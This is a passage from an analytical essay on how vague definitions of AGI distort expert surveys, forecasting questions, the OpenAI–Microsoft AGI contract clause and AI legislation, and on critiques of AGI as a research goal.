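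Ambiguity does more obvious harm when people compare surveys. Experts have answered questions about "HLMI" in at least three senses:

- In 2012 and 2013, it meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.
- In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the H stood for "human-level", and machines had to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.
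- In 2023, it meant doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by about 2040 to 2050, and experts surveyed in 2023 gave the same chance by 2047. The later group was predicting a much more demanding achievement, so someone who compares only the dates will wrongly conclude that expectations hardly changed in ten years.

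Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap from the 2023 survey but pairs it with the 2012 definition, which refers to most professions. Under that definition the gap would not be puzzling, because machines would naturally take longer to master every occupation than to master most of them.

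### Settling a forecast

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus deal with this problem by attaching resolution criteria to each question, which state when the answer will count as yes or no. One Metaculus question is about "human-machine intelligence parity", but its criteria concern performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. The question resolves as yes if a machine passes, so a forecaster who wants a good score should predict the exam results, even if she thinks parity also requires common sense. The forecasters' scores are still valid, but a newspaper that quotes the question's title without the criteria will mislead its readers.

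Criteria can also be incomplete. Suppose someone had asked in August 2026 whether any model would score 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9 per cent with one harness and 62.7 per cent with the other, so the answer would have depended on which harness counted, which the question didn't specify. This is much easier to fix than a dispute about intelligence, because the next question can name the harness.

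Clear criteria let us tell when a forecast was wrong, though they don't make forecasters agree or make them right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected problems of this kind to take AI another 27 years. OpenAI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, came about three years later, so those researchers were badly wrong.

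Some events are too complicated for a simple test, so forecasters let a panel judge whether they have happened. *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The post originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance. A reader correctly objected that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match.

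The two can differ widely. If every expert is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and the rest will choose the moderate one, the average answer is 23 per cent, although nobody thinks the rapid scenario has any chance of winning the vote. The average is also 23 per cent if every expert thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the results, corrected the wording.

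### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A forecaster who disagrees with how a question is resolved loses some points, but for several years OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which far more depended on whether AGI had arrived.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It described an AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each "to the world-expert level", like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract used a different definition. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the agreement became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The agreement defines AGI almost exactly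 as OpenAI's charter does, by performance at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition by being slightly better than people at thousands of ordinary jobs, without reaching world-expert level in any field.

The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights would not extend to an AGI. By 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had the job of deciding when AGI had been attained, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. Parties to a contract can usually work with vague terms, such as "reasonable notice", but here OpenAI's board would apply the vague term, and Microsoft would lose valuable rights if the board decided that AGI had been attained.

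A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set a more definite test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes press reports that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit can be measured, but it is only loosely connected to ability. If three companies built equally capable systems and competed on price, none of them might earn $100 billion, while a company without competitors might earn it from a much weaker product. The figure makes more sense as a way to ensure that investors got paid before their rights ran out.

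On 28 October OpenAI (2025) announced a revised agreement. If the company declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The announcement named neither the panel's members nor its criteria. The new terms also made less depend on the panel:

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | 2032, even for models built after AGI |
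| Use of its confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service | At AGI |

In a joint statement with Microsoft the following February, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged. On 27 April, however, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their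 deal* also reported that it was gone.

Less than five months after the terms changed, Brockman was talking about the AGI era. Under the old terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the result. OpenAI would have had a financial reason to favour a definition that was easy to meet, and Microsoft a reason to favour one that was hard to meet. The companies avoided this conflict by replacing a vague event with dates and a sum of money, without having to agree on what intelligence is.

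### Laws that count something else

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem in the same way. The European Union's AI Act (2024), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all regulate AI without defining intelligence. The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, and so needs stricter rules, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure for large developers.

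Computing power and revenue are measurable but crude proxies for the capabilities that worry lawmakers. If a developer finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model may fall below the law's threshold. But a company can work out in advance whether such a law applies to it, which would be much harder if the law applied to "human-level intelligence". OpenAI and Microsoft also used computing power as a proxy in 2025, when they agreed on limits to how much Microsoft could use if it tried to build an AGI with OpenAI's technology.

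In September 2026, an executive order told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the legal definition stayed the same, so no company's duties changed. Any harm would come from ambiguity, because a reader who knows "superintelligence" as the word for machines far more capable than people could easily misunderstand an official report about a program that sorts forms.

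### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and their 14 co-authors were thinking of research when they wrote *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*. They identify six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about goals | Repeating claims about AGI without asking what the speaker means by it |
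| Supercharging bad science | Loose concepts lead to claims that are hard to test | Crediting a model with "imagination" because it links objects to a wider scene |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a choice of values as a technical matter | Offering "universal intelligence" as a neutral measure |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money decides which goals researchers pursue | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
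| Generality debt | Researchers put off decisions because the system is supposed to be general | Praising "generality" without choosing among at least eight meanings of it |
| Normalized exclusion | People with relevant knowledge have no say in the goals | Announcing that AI can replace experts without consulting them |

The contract with Microsoft shows how an illusion of consensus can arise. In 2024 an engineer who had read OpenAI's charter and an investor who had read about the $100 billion could both have said that the company was working towards AGI, while having different goals in mind. Grace and colleagues found something similar about dates. When they asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, only 10 per cent answered "a lot", although the survey's forecasts varied widely.

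Some of the six traps would remain even if everyone agreed on what AGI meant. The illusion of consensus would largely disappear, and researchers would find it easier to design proper tests, but companies would still chase profitable goals and could still leave out the people affected. The paper's example of a badly chosen goal is OpenAI's economic definition, which is clearer than most. The paper grants that good definitions might avoid some of the traps, but argues that "AGI" now carries so much hype that no definition could make it safe to use. It recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals instead of one grand one.

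A specific-sounding goal can have the same fault. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. A few months later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" then. If they choose the definition after seeing what they have built, they are almost certain to meet the goal.

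### A milestone nobody can act on

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that even a perfect definition of AGI wouldn't help much. In a 2025 essay, they argue that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, is not a milestone. When the Manhattan Project succeeded, nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and it immediately affected the world. They expect that people will be able to doubt whether AGI has been achieved, and that its effects won't be immediate. If a company declares that it has built AGI, they say, businesses and governments have no reason to do anything differently, whatever definition the company uses.

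They reach this conclusion by considering three kinds of definition. Some, like OpenAI's, depend on the system's impact. But whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on patients, so we can't find out by testing it in a laboratory. Others require a machine to understand or reason as people do, but this is hard to observe, and AI could transform the economy without it. The rest rely on behaviour in tests, and developers can learn to beat a test without making anything useful. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but when it is released they can measure only its abilities.

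Kapoor and Narayanan expect those effects to take decades, as they did with electricity and computers, because firms have to develop products, retrain workers and reorganize. They also distinguish capability from power. A model capable of running a factory has no power over one until somebody gives it control. If they are right about both, a declaration of AGI is no reason for alarm. But the timeline is a prediction about how quickly firms will adopt AI, and the distinction between capability and power is reassuring only if people keep refusing to hand over control when it would be profitable.

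Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion is too broad in one respect. Under the 2025 contract, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, so the companies had agreed to make AGI an event with consequences. Some abilities may also call for a quick response without any contract. If a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, a government would want to know that day. Kapoor and Narayanan want early warning of AI that improves itself, and note that definitions of AGI don't capture this. Their argument is strongest against using "AGI" as the warning sign, and it leaves room for warnings about particular abilities.

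### What a loose goal is good for

People who defend the term can reply that researchers often do well with a loose goal. Charities raise money for "a cure for cancer", although cancer is hundreds of diseases and will probably need many cures. The phrase attracts donors and young scientists, and it does little damage because nobody designs an experiment around it. A laboratory studies one kind of tumour and decides beforehand what would count as success. "AGI" can be useful in the same way, and Irving still finds it so. It does damage when people use it where they need a precise target, as the lawyers did in 2019.

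Defenders can also argue that expecting general systems helped people anticipate later progress. In the 2019 announcement, Brockman observed that advances in vision, games, translation and writing had all come from neural networks and growing computing power, and he expected the same approach to lead much further. Large language models have since learned thousands of tasks that once seemed to need separate programs, which has repeatedly surprised people who expected each task to need its own. But the useful belief was about neural networks, and a forecaster could hold it without any opinion about AGI.

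Expecting human-level AI early doesn't seem to have helped people make short-term predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's progress about equally well, and the slight advantage of those with later dates could easily be due to chance. However, one year is a short test, and people in both groups may have expected general methods to keep improving.
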